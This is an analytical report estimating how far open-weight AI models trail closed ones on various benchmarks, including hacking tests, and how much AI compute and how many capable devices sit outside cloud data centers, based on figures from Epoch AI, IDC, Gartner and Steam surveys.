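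*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives newer figures from an index with a fixed scale, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 had 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

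When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, it trailed the best hosted models by only 64 days. The lag then grew by a day every day because no stronger open-weight model appeared. Release-day figures therefore show the lag at its lowest. A daily average like Epoch AI's better reflects how far behind people who rely on open models typically are.

These models are very large. Kimi K3, which came out in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shockwave* (2026). At 4 bits per parameter, its weights would take up 1,400 GB, nearly all the memory of an eight-chip B200 server. Most people who use such a model will do so through a host.

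### Models that fit a gaming card or laptop

In August 2025, Epoch AI measured how far open models that fit on a single gaming card lag behind the best models of any kind. It first calculated the largest model that the best card of the time could hold at 4 bits with a context of 8,000 tokens. The limit was about 28 billion parameters for Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the newer RTX 5090. It then fitted one straight line to the scores of the strongest open models under those limits and another to the scores of the best models overall. The lag is the average distance between the two lines.

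| Measure | What it is based on | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of tests, including the next two | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between competing answers | 12.4 months |

LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, about seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

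The first three measures overlap, so they are weaker evidence than three independent measures would be. LM Arena is the only one that reflects user preferences, and it showed a lag of a year. But small models were also improving faster on it, gaining about 125 points a year compared with 80 for the best models.

Some of the study's choices make small models look better than they are. Epoch AI collected existing scores instead of testing each model at 4 bits, so its estimate of the lag probably omits any accuracy lost to quantization. Models that reason at length also need more working memory than the study assumed, which leaves less room for weights. However, an owner who accepts slow answers can run a larger model by keeping part of it in ordinary memory, which Epoch AI thinks would reduce the lag modestly.

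The earlier study is more than a year old, but the scores used in Epoch AI's May 2026 study allow a rough update. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters and fits on one card because it takes up about 18 GB at 4 bits. The hosted version scored 144.9 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.3 in April 2025, so the Qwen model was at least ten months behind, within the older range of 6 to 12 months.

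The same scores suggest that the capability gap between server-sized open models and those that fit on a gaming card is smaller than the gap between closed and open models. Kimi K2.5, with about a trillion parameters, came out a month before the Qwen model and scored 148.2, only 3.3 points higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best closed model that February, scored 8.4 points above Kimi. But this comparison uses only one gaming-card model and one index, and the plausible range for that model's score is 141 to 151. Epoch AI also warns that small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks.

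### Models that fit a phone

There is much less evidence about models that run on phones. Epoch AI's data from August 2025 include Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, which has 4 billion parameters. It scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, a level OpenAI's o1-mini had passed eleven months earlier. It scored only 52% on MMLU-Pro, where Claude 3 Opus had reached 70% in February 2024, so the lag on that test was at least 17 months.

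One likely reason for the difference is that a small model can learn to reason through a science problem but has too few weights to store the range of facts that MMLU-Pro tests. Tuning or chance may also matter, because Tencent's 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower than the smaller one on GPQA Diamond. Baseten considers one or two billion parameters practical on a good phone, so the models that phones run are probably further behind than the 4-billion-parameter model.

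### Public tests, private tests and faulty hosting

Developers can train a model, by accident or on purpose, on a public benchmark's questions or on very similar tasks, but this is harder when the questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) compares results on public and private tests, using 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. For each benchmark, it sets a series of score thresholds and measures the months between the first closed model crossing each one and the first open model doing so. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

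The method has weaknesses. Most benchmarks don't test every important model, so someone has to judge whether the first open model recorded as crossing the threshold was the first that could have. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgments, and the researchers overruled some. Two private tests may also favor closed models, because OpenAI has access to most of the FrontierMath problems, and companies that serve closed models receive the ARC-AGI questions when those models take the tests.

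Poor hosting may also widen the measured gap. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and use another company that hosts the model. If that company has set the model up badly, its answers get slightly worse in ways that are hard to notice. Someone who runs the same weights correctly at home would then get better results than the test implies.

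In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoided this problem by downloading the model's weights and running them on its own cloud servers. It also reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check its setup. GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. CAISI judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Faulty hosting therefore can't explain most of the gap.

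CAISI's results for individual tests also show how much the choice of test matters:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science, public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs, private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

On GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2 scores within about four points of all three closed models. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, GPT-5.5 scores nearly twice as high as GLM-5.2. The gap is wider on PortBench partly because the test is secret. But all four models also score close to the maximum on GPQA Diamond, which leaves little room for a gap. PortBench also requires rewriting a whole program, which takes far more steps than answering a multiple-choice question.

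The gap may be even larger in practical work. *How far behind are open models?* speculates that large closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers, and care less about benchmark scores. Closed developers also hold back some of their strongest models, so estimates of the lag based on released models leave these out. This omission matters for judging how far ahead the developers are, but less for a user choosing between a hosted model and a local one.

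### Long tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open and closed models on hacking tasks of different lengths. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* first covers 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. On these, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

AISI also tested the models on simulated attacks against whole computer networks. One of these, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which matched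 Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks, did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-sized model that was seven months older.

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. It is also unclear whether a model that stalled lacked the skill for one step or lost track of a long plan. The results are still consistent with PortBench, and a slow home machine would be most useful for long unattended work. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

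Kimi K3 placed near the top closed models on several public rankings in July 2026, but UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the next leading open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. Open models also trailed by about seven months on a very different test, assembling IKEA furniture from photos, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

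### Whether the lag is shrinking

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that the time open models take to catch up with closed ones halves with each era of language models. They identify three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and use separate benchmarks for each. For each era, they measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model. This took 8.5 months for reasoning, from OpenAI's o1-preview to an updated DeepSeek-R1, and 4.8 months for agents, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.6.

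That is a lot to conclude from three cases. The result also depends on which closed model the measurement starts from. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis's agent tests, and an open model took six months to pass GPT-5.2. More importantly, SemiAnalysis measures the time to match the first model of an era, and by then the closed developers have released newer ones. Its staff's own habits suggest that a gap remains. Kimi K3 scores higher than Claude Fable 5 on its tests, but staff still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because of the products Anthropic has built around it.

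*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) shows how easily one index can mislead. On Artificial Analysis' main index, the lag had been shrinking since mid-2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on December 3, 2026. Dborin didn't take the title's forecast seriously, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks was almost flat at just under five months. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on December 3, 2026.

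Other measurements disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed to 4 to 7 months, from 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at its smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and growing since. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought Kimi K3 was at least four months behind and probably six. That was fewer months than before, but he added that the months had become "denser", with more progress in each. A roughly constant lag of four to ten months, depending on the test, fits most of this evidence better than a steady decline to zero.

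### How many everyday questions local models can answer

Many of the questions people ask a chatbot don't need the best model. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), at Stanford University and the hosting company Together AI, estimated how many a local model could handle. They used a million real-world queries, a mix of chat messages and reasoning questions, to test more than 20 local models and eight accelerators (the chips that run the models), including Apple's M4 Max laptop chip. For each query, they measured accuracy, energy, delay and power. Other language models graded the open-ended answers, which is the only practical way to grade so many but may miss some convincing mistakes.

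Local models answered 88.7% of the queries accurately, though the rate varied by subject. The paper also reports that the share local models could handle rose from 23.2% in 2023 to 71.3% in 2025. The 88.7% figure apparently comes from sending each query to whichever local model does best on it, and the 71.3% figure from using only the best single model. A person at home can't know in advance which model will get a question right, so 71.3% is closer to what they would experience.

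The definition of "local" is also broad. It covers models with up to 20 billion *active* parameters, including GPT-OSS-120B, which is too large for a gaming graphics card or an ordinary laptop.

The measure in the paper's title, accuracy divided by the power the chip draws, improved 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. Accuracy rose from 23.2% to 71.3%, which accounts for a factor of about 3.1, and more efficient hardware accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.7. Running the same model, data-center chips still delivered at least 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as local chips.

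All the queries were single-turn, meaning one question and one answer. This leaves out long conversations, in which an early mistake can affect every later answer, and agents that work through dozens of steps with tools. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from errors completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time. Agents also use far more tokens than people asking questions. Local models that could answer seven in ten questions might therefore be suitable for a much smaller share of all tokens.

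### When a fixed capability becomes local

With a constant lag, open-weight models gain any particular capability, such as passing a certain exam or finding a certain kind of software flaw, a predictable time after the best closed model first has it. But they always lack the newest capabilities, because the best closed models keep improving.

If progress speeds up, a constant lag in months means a growing gap in ability. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, an organization that measures how long a task (in human working time) AI models can complete. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months and finds that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At those rates, closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open ones can. If the doubling time fell to four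 months and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would be 2.14.

For many users, a fixed level of capability is enough. A developer commenting on *How far behind are open models?* has access to both Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.6 27B, but sometimes picks the smaller model because it needs closer supervision, which leaves the developer with a better understanding of the code. Fixed levels also matter for preventing misuse, because a model that can do something dangerous can still do it after better models appear.

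In June 2026, the best open-weight model was still far behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at writing exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break into a computer. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April and described it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. The company gave access only to selected defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. CAISI's exploit-writing test awards points for how much control over the target program a model achieves. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 got 21% of the points, against 57% for Mythos Preview.

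In July, AISI described the lag as time for defenders to prepare. It cautioned that the past lag of 4 to 7 months did not show whether open models would repeat the jump Mythos Preview had made. If they did, with the same lag, they would reach that ability between August and November.

Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 29, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's newest model, could also build complete exploits on its own. Epoch AI later used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 still trailed the best closed models by six to seven months on Barry's measure.

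People with only a gaming card have to wait longer. Some time between spring 2027 and spring 2028 seems more likely than October 2026 to April 2027, the range given by adding Epoch AI's estimated lag of 6 to 12 months to the April announcement. That estimate comes mostly from public tests of short questions, whereas writing an exploit is a long task, and the lag on private tests is nearly twice as long.

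## Chip ownership and server spending: how much compute sits on organizations' own premises

An organization that wants to run a server-sized open-weight model on its own premises has to buy data-center chips, which outsiders can count. Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips, and IDC, a market research firm, tracks spending on AI servers by the type of environment they are used in. Their figures suggest that on-premises computing accounts for only a modest share, probably about a tenth of the chips or less and under 15% of the spending, though neither source measures it directly.

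### How Epoch AI estimates ownership

No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI estimates how many chips each maker has sold, mainly from the maker's reported revenue and the average price of a chip. It then converts these counts to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could perform as many 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

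Google's TPU chips and Amazon's Trainium chips are easy to assign to an owner because, through 2025, each company kept the chips it designed. Nvidia's chips, which provide most of the world's AI compute (computing power), are harder to assign because they have many buyers.

Analysts estimate that Meta provided about 9.5% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Data-center products brought in about 88% of that revenue, and Epoch AI assumes Meta bought nothing else, so Meta's share of data-center revenue was 9.5 ÷ 0.88, or about 11%. Epoch AI raised this to about 13% for 2025 because Meta's capital spending had grown so fast that a constant share would have meant a smaller fraction of that spending was going to Nvidia. The shares of all the large buyers also have to match what Nvidia tells investors, such as that large cloud companies provided about half of its data-center revenue in most quarters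 of 2025. The biggest buyers probably pay 5–10% less per chip than others, so Epoch AI increases their chip counts by 3–6%.

Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo model, which calculates the result many times, using new random values drawn from a plausible range for each input. The published figure is the median of these results.

Epoch AI could check its estimate for CoreWeave, the largest of the "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that focus on AI), against the company's revenue. It estimated the number of chips from the electrical capacity CoreWeave reports and calculated that renting them out would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion. The estimates for the largest buyers are less certain because they extend analysts' figures from 2024 and early 2025.

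Those largest buyers are the hyperscalers, the companies with the biggest fleets of data centers. Epoch AI estimates that five US hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had about a quarter. An earlier Epoch AI release put the five companies' share lower, at about two-thirds, up from about 60%, but showed a similar increase.

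### Who owns the other 29%

Epoch AI separately estimates how much compute a few other owners hold. Subtracting those amounts leaves about a sixth of the world's AI compute with no named owner.

| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Five US hyperscalers | 14.2 million | 71% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | just over 1 million | just over 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
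| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Everyone else | about 3.3 million | about 17% |

The last row is consistent with Epoch AI's statement that roughly a quarter of Nvidia compute belongs to owners it doesn't list, since Nvidia had sold just over 13 million H100-equivalents by then.

Epoch AI thinks neoclouds such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda may own most of this remainder. Nvidia reports that "sovereign AI", its term for projects that foreign governments support, made up 15% of its data-center revenue in 2025. This group overlaps with the neoclouds, because companies own most of these projects and many of those companies are neoclouds. Other owners listed by Epoch AI include businesses that buy chips for greater control or privacy, and scientific institutions such as the US national laboratories, which use many of their chips for conventional supercomputing. Tesla had 120,000 H100-equivalents for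 training, mostly for self-driving cars.

If neoclouds own just over half of the remainder, the other buyers together own about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 8% of the world total. That 8% would include chips owned by Tesla and the national laboratories as well as those owned by hospitals, banks, universities and factories.

Smuggling could make their share even smaller. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to mainland China in 2024 and 2025. It assumes that none of these came from the largest buyers' orders, so they must be counted in the last row of the table. At the top of the range, they would make up almost half of that row.

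On the other hand, some of the Chinese companies' million H100-equivalents are presumably in their own server rooms. Epoch AI treats all Chinese buyers as one group, so its data can't show how many.

### Why "not a hyperscaler" doesn't mean on-premises

A fall in the hyperscalers' share of the world's chips would be weak evidence that computing is moving to customers' own premises. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data center. A hyperscaler doesn't own those chips, but any Claude request that runs on them still passes through Anthropic. Anthropic has also ordered $21 billion of Google's TPUs for itself. As these arrive, the hyperscalers' share will tend to fall even if no chips move to users' premises.

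In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia's data-center revenue was $107.6 billion, of which $60.1 billion came from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from a category called "AI Clouds/Industrial/Enterprise", according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The second category grew by 195% in a year while total data-center revenue grew by 110%, so the category's share of the total must have risen from about 31% to 44%.

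That is a large shift, but the category combines neoclouds with ordinary companies, and neoclouds could account for nearly all of it. Nvidia also seems to have changed which customers it counts as hyperscalers. The new figures imply that hyperscalers provided 69% of data-center revenue a year earlier, whereas its older statements suggest about 60%. The growth rates are informative, but the shares aren't comparable with Epoch AI's.

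The 71% owned by hyperscalers includes some self-hosting on rented machines, so not all of it is hosted inference. When a company rents a server from Amazon and runs an open-weight model on it, Epoch AI credits the chips to Amazon, even though the cloud company normally can't read the requests.

### What IDC counts as cloud

IDC measures quarterly spending on AI servers and storage, so its figures reflect new purchases sooner than a count of all existing chips would. Spending totaled $82.0 billion in the second quarter of 2025, and 84.1% of it went into "cloud and shared environments", according to IDC's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Spending to Reach $758Bn USD Mark by 2029* (2025). The share was over 86% in the third quarter, according to *AI Infrastructure Spending Reached a Record $86B in Q3 2025* (Fernandez, 2026).

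In dollars, spending outside the cloud fell from $13.0 billion to at most about $12 billion, while the total grew by 5%. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, and a couple of large orders could account for the difference. The third quarter of 2025 is the latest with a published split between cloud and non-cloud spending. IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Caps Historic Year at ~$90 Billion in Q4 2025* (2026) and *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026) give totals and regional breakdowns but no cloud share.

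The other 14–16% is presumably equipment that serves one organization, whether in its own server room or in space it rents in someone else's data center. Some of it belongs to technology companies. In the second quarter of 2025, hyperscalers, cloud companies and digital service providers accounted for 86.7% of spending, while 84.1% of spending went into cloud and shared environments, so at least 2.6% went to dedicated equipment for these companies. All other buyers spent at most 13.3%, or $10.9 billion.

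That is an upper limit for language models on companies' premises, and probably well above the true figure. IDC includes servers for training models, for running them, and for traditional applications with some AI functions. A bank that buys servers to add machine learning to its fraud checks could be buying "AI infrastructure" without running a language model.

### Dell, HPE and the branded server makers

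Server makers' sales figures are more recent. Hyperscalers order many of their servers, built to their own designs, directly from contract manufacturers. IDC calls this category "ODM Direct", and Tom's Hardware's *Arm servers capture over 45 percent of data center market revenue* describes it as custom machines for hyperscalers. Other companies are more likely to buy from a brand such as Dell or Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), so branded sales should give some idea of demand outside the hyperscalers.

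The table gives IDC's figures for all servers, including those without AI chips. Figures for the third quarters come from Seminara and Fernandez (2025), for the fourth from Seminara and Fernandez (2026), for the first from IT-Online, and for the second from *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026).

| Quarter | All servers | ODM Direct | Dell | HPE |
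|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | $69.8B | $31.5B (45.1%) | $6.8B (9.7%) | $3.5B (5.0%) |
| Q4 2024 | $82.2B | $41.5B (50.5%) | $5.5B (6.7%) | $4.2B (5.2%) |
| Q1 2025 | $94.1B | $60.3B (64.1%) | $5.9B (6.3%) | $3.2B (3.4%) |
| Q2 2025 | $109.4B | $66.3B (60.6%) | $8.4B (7.7%) | $4.0B (3.7%) |
| Q3 2025 | $112.4B | $66.8B (59.4%) | $9.3B (8.3%) | $3.4B (3.0%) |
| Q4 2025 | $125.3B | $66.6B (53.2%) | $12.6B (10.0%) | $3.9B (3.1%) |
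| Q1 2026 | $122.6B | $61.5B (50.2%) | $20.3B (16.5%) | $3.7B (3.0%) |
| Q2 2026 | $166.3B | $89.7B (53.9%) | $22.2B (13.4%) | $5.9B (3.5%) |

HPE's quarterly revenue rose 69% over the period while its market share fell from 5.0% to 3.5%, as one would expect if companies were buying more servers of their own but the cloud was growing faster. But Dell's revenue more than tripled and its share rose. As a group, the branded makers have been gaining on ODM Direct since early 2025, although ODM Direct recovered somewhat in the latest quarter.

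Some companies are bringing AI in-house, but large numbers of Dell's AI servers also seem to go to cloud builders. Dell Technologies (2026) reports $22.0 billion in AI server revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, and a backlog of $132.3 billion. More than 7,500 customers are deploying what it calls AI Factories. Jeff Clarke, its chief operating officer, said that Dell vets orders for the customer's access to capital, land and power. This suggests that some customers are building data centers, since a hospital adding a rack to its server room wouldn't need land.

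IDC's spending figures support the same conclusion. Dell expects to sell $78 billion of AI servers in its financial year to January 2027, according to CBINEWS's *戴尔科技集团公布 2027 财年第三财季财报* (2026). IDC forecasts $497 billion in AI infrastructure spending for 2026. If 14% of that were outside the cloud, as in late 2025, all makers combined would sell about $70 billion there, less than Dell alone expects to sell in total. Unless the share outside the cloud has jumped, a good part of what Dell sells must end up in clouds.

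Stolarski, at IDC, says neoclouds, sovereign projects, and enterprises that are beginning to use agents and run models are broadening demand beyond the largest hyperscalers. Only the enterprises are clearly candidates for on-premises use, and Stolarski describes their effect as longer-run.

Part of the growth in revenue also comes from higher prices. The average server with GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia makes, cost about $170,200 in the second quarter of 2026, 44% more than a year earlier, and makers shipped 11% fewer of them. They attribute this mainly to the cost of memory and a shortage of components. A company that spent 44% more on AI servers could therefore have bought no more of them than the year before. Newer servers are more powerful, though, so computing capacity probably didn't fall with the number of machines.

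### Closed models on customers' premises

Some on-premises servers run closed models, such as the Gemini models that Google delivers through Google Distributed Cloud. Confidential computing keeps customers from copying the weights, and because it is built into the chips, other developers can use it to protect their models too.

Neither Epoch AI nor IDC separates these installations from other servers. IDC would presumably count them as dedicated equipment, along with a university cluster running open weights. When Google supplies the hardware, as it does for the air-gapped version, it isn't clear whether a count like Epoch AI's would treat Google or the customer as the owner.

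The hardware figures understate how much an air-gapped closed model differs from a downloaded open one for oversight. Google had to sign a contract and deliver the system even for the air-gapped version of Gemini, so it knows who the customer is and could have declined to sell. When a company downloads open weights and runs them on a Dell server, nobody has the same chance to identify the company or turn it down.

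### What the chips are used for

Ownership data can't show whether a chip is running a language model, training one or doing neither. Epoch AI has tried to fill part of this gap by estimating how much compute the leading developers use, most of which they rent or get from a parent company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
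|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has directly disclosed its power capacity over time. That capacity reached 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted it to a number of chips using Nvidia's sales mix and each chip's power needs. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion in cloud spending gave nearly the same number, 1.64 million. The DeepMind and Meta figures are less certain because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips.

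Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Not all of the 20 million that chipmakers had sold were running yet. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running, and the five used about half.

Much of the rest did work unrelated to chatbots. Meta uses large models to choose posts and advertisements on Instagram, and by outside estimates this kind of work took up about half of its chips in mid-2025. Other chips generate images and video or support research in biology and robotics. Smaller language-model developers and companies that host open-weight models also use some.

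Even the leading developers use only part of their compute to answer requests. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research, including training. Anthropic spent more on research and training than on inference, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Gartner (2026) forecasts that customers who rent AI computing from clouds will put 55% of their 2026 spending toward inference and the rest toward training.

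A small share of the world's chips could therefore run a much larger share of its language-model inference. If all five developers had split their compute as OpenAI did, they would have used about 3.1 million H100-equivalents for inference. Buyers other than clouds and big technology companies may own another 1.6 million. If every one of those chips ran language models around the clock, they would make up a third of the combined total.

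The chips in that group certainly don't all run language models around the clock. The group includes Tesla's training cluster and the national laboratories' supercomputers, and a company's server is often idle outside office hours. If a quarter of the chips ran language models, and did so for a quarter of the time, on-premises inference would be about 3% of the combined total, assuming the five developers' chips still ran around the clock. The ownership data don't show where the true figure falls in the tenfold range between 3% and a third. On-premises servers also tend to have fewer simultaneous users than a host's servers, so they produce fewer tokens for each hour a chip is busy.

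## Device counts: phones, laptops and their built-in models

Counts of data-center chips leave out most of the machines that can run a model. Hundreds of millions of phones, laptops and gaming PCs have enough memory for a small language model. Analysts count shipments of these devices fairly well, but there is very little data on how often people run models on them.

### Phones

A model with 3 billion parameters takes about 1.5 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, but makers ask for much more memory because other apps use it too. The first iPhones with Apple's built-in models had 8 GB. For its newest set of features, Google requires at least 12 GB, an approved chip and a long commitment to software updates, according to Android Authority's *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* (2026).

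Google (2026) reported in April that Gemini Nano, Android's built-in model, had become available on over 140 million devices. That is less than 5% of the 3 billion active Android devices Google counted in 2021. The latest version, Gemini Nano 4, is rarer. In August, Google listed only seven phone models that support it: four Pixel 11 models and three Samsung foldables.

Apple doesn't publish a comparable number. It sells well over 200 million iPhones a year, and every iPhone it has launched since September 2024 can run its built-in AI models. Allowing for older iPhones that stayed on sale, around 500 million iPhones can probably run them.

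Phone sales are falling, but sales of the premium phones that run built-in models may be little affected. Gartner (2026) forecast in February that phone shipments would drop 8.4% in 2026 because of memory prices. It expected buyers of basic phones to leave the market five times as fast as buyers of premium ones.

### Laptops and the "AI PC" label

Gartner (2025) projected that makers would ship 77.8 million "AI PCs" in 2025, or 31% of all PCs, up from 15.6% in 2024. Channelwise (2026) reprints Gartner's totals for all PCs, which were about 247 million in 2024 and 270 million in 2025. These figures imply that makers had shipped roughly 115 million AI PCs by the end of 2025.

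Gartner counts any PC with a neural processing unit (NPU), a part of the processor that does neural-network arithmetic at low power, as an "AI PC". The label is a poor guide to whether a machine can run a useful language model. A MacBook with 8 GB of memory qualifies, while a gaming desktop with a 24 GB graphics card may not, even though the desktop can run far better models. An NPU saves battery and can speed up prompt processing, but it does much less to speed up text generation, which depends mainly on memory bandwidth.

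Microsoft's stricter label, "Copilot+ PC", requires 16 GB of memory and a fast NPU. A 16 GB laptop can hold a model of roughly 8 to 14 billion parameters alongside the owner's other programs. A 32 GB laptop can hold a model of about 30 billion parameters, though a dense model of that size will run slowly on ordinary laptop memory.

There seems to be no public count of PCs by memory size. If half of the 517 million PCs shipped in 2024 and 2025 had at least 16 GB of memory, that would be about 260 million PCs. The half is a guess, and the estimate leaves out older PCs with that much memory.

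Growth in AI PCs has slowed. In 2025, Gartner expected them to reach 143 million units and 55% of the market in 2026. By February 2026, it did not expect them to reach even 50% until 2028. It also expected total PC shipments to fall by 10.4% in 2026, which would mean at most about 120 million AI PCs that year, and it expected businesses to keep their PCs 15% longer and consumers 20% longer.

PC makers shipped 62.7 million machines in the third quarter, 20.1% fewer than a year earlier, according to IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026). That was a steeper fall than the one forecast for the full year. Part of it came from sellers who had stocked up early to beat price increases, so demand fell less than shipments. But IDC (2026) expects no real relief from the memory shortage before the end of 2027. Until then, the number of capable laptops will probably grow slowly, mostly as people replace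 old machines rather than buy new ones specially for AI.

### Gaming cards

The best evidence on gaming cards comes from Steam, the largest online store for PC games. Valve, which owns Steam, surveys its users' hardware every month. BottleneckPC's *Steam Hardware Survey August 2026* (2026) relays these shares for graphics memory:

| Graphics memory | Share of Steam machines, August 2026 |
|---|---|
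| 8 GB | 25.74% |
| 12 GB | 12.99% |
| 16 GB | 26.92% |
| 24 GB | 5.41% |
| 32 GB | 1.34% |

At face value, a third of machines running Steam have a 16, 24 or 32 GB graphics card. TechRadar (2026) put the share with 16 GB or more at 36% in July. Valve reported 132 million monthly players for 2021, so a third would be about 44 million machines, or more if Steam has grown since.

That is probably far too high for dedicated graphics cards. HotHardware suspects that the 16 GB figure includes many machines with integrated graphics, which borrow the computer's main memory, and that Steam sometimes mistakes main memory for graphics memory. The survey's list of cards supports this. The fifteen most common cards account for 41% of Windows machines, but only three of them come with 16 GB, and two of those three are also sold with 8 GB. At most 16% of the machines with a top-fifteen card can have 16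 GB. *November Steam Survey* (Schroth, 2026) reports that the RTX 5070 narrowly passed the RTX 3060 in November to become the most common card. Both cards typically have 12 GB.

The trend is even less reliable. TechRadar notes that only 6.8% of Steam machines had 16 GB in August 2025, so the share apparently quadrupled in a year, probably because Valve changed how it measures. A real increase of that size would mean that about 26 million players acquired such a card while prices were soaring. *Steam addresses issue misrepresenting VRAM data in hardware surveys* (Saha, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Valve fixed a bug in a test version of its software and began counting only the card with the most memory in machines that have several.

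A reasonable guess is that about 15% of Steam machines, or 20 million, have graphics cards with 16 GB or more of memory. Machines with integrated graphics can also run models, using shared memory, but more slowly.

### Machines with 128 GB or more

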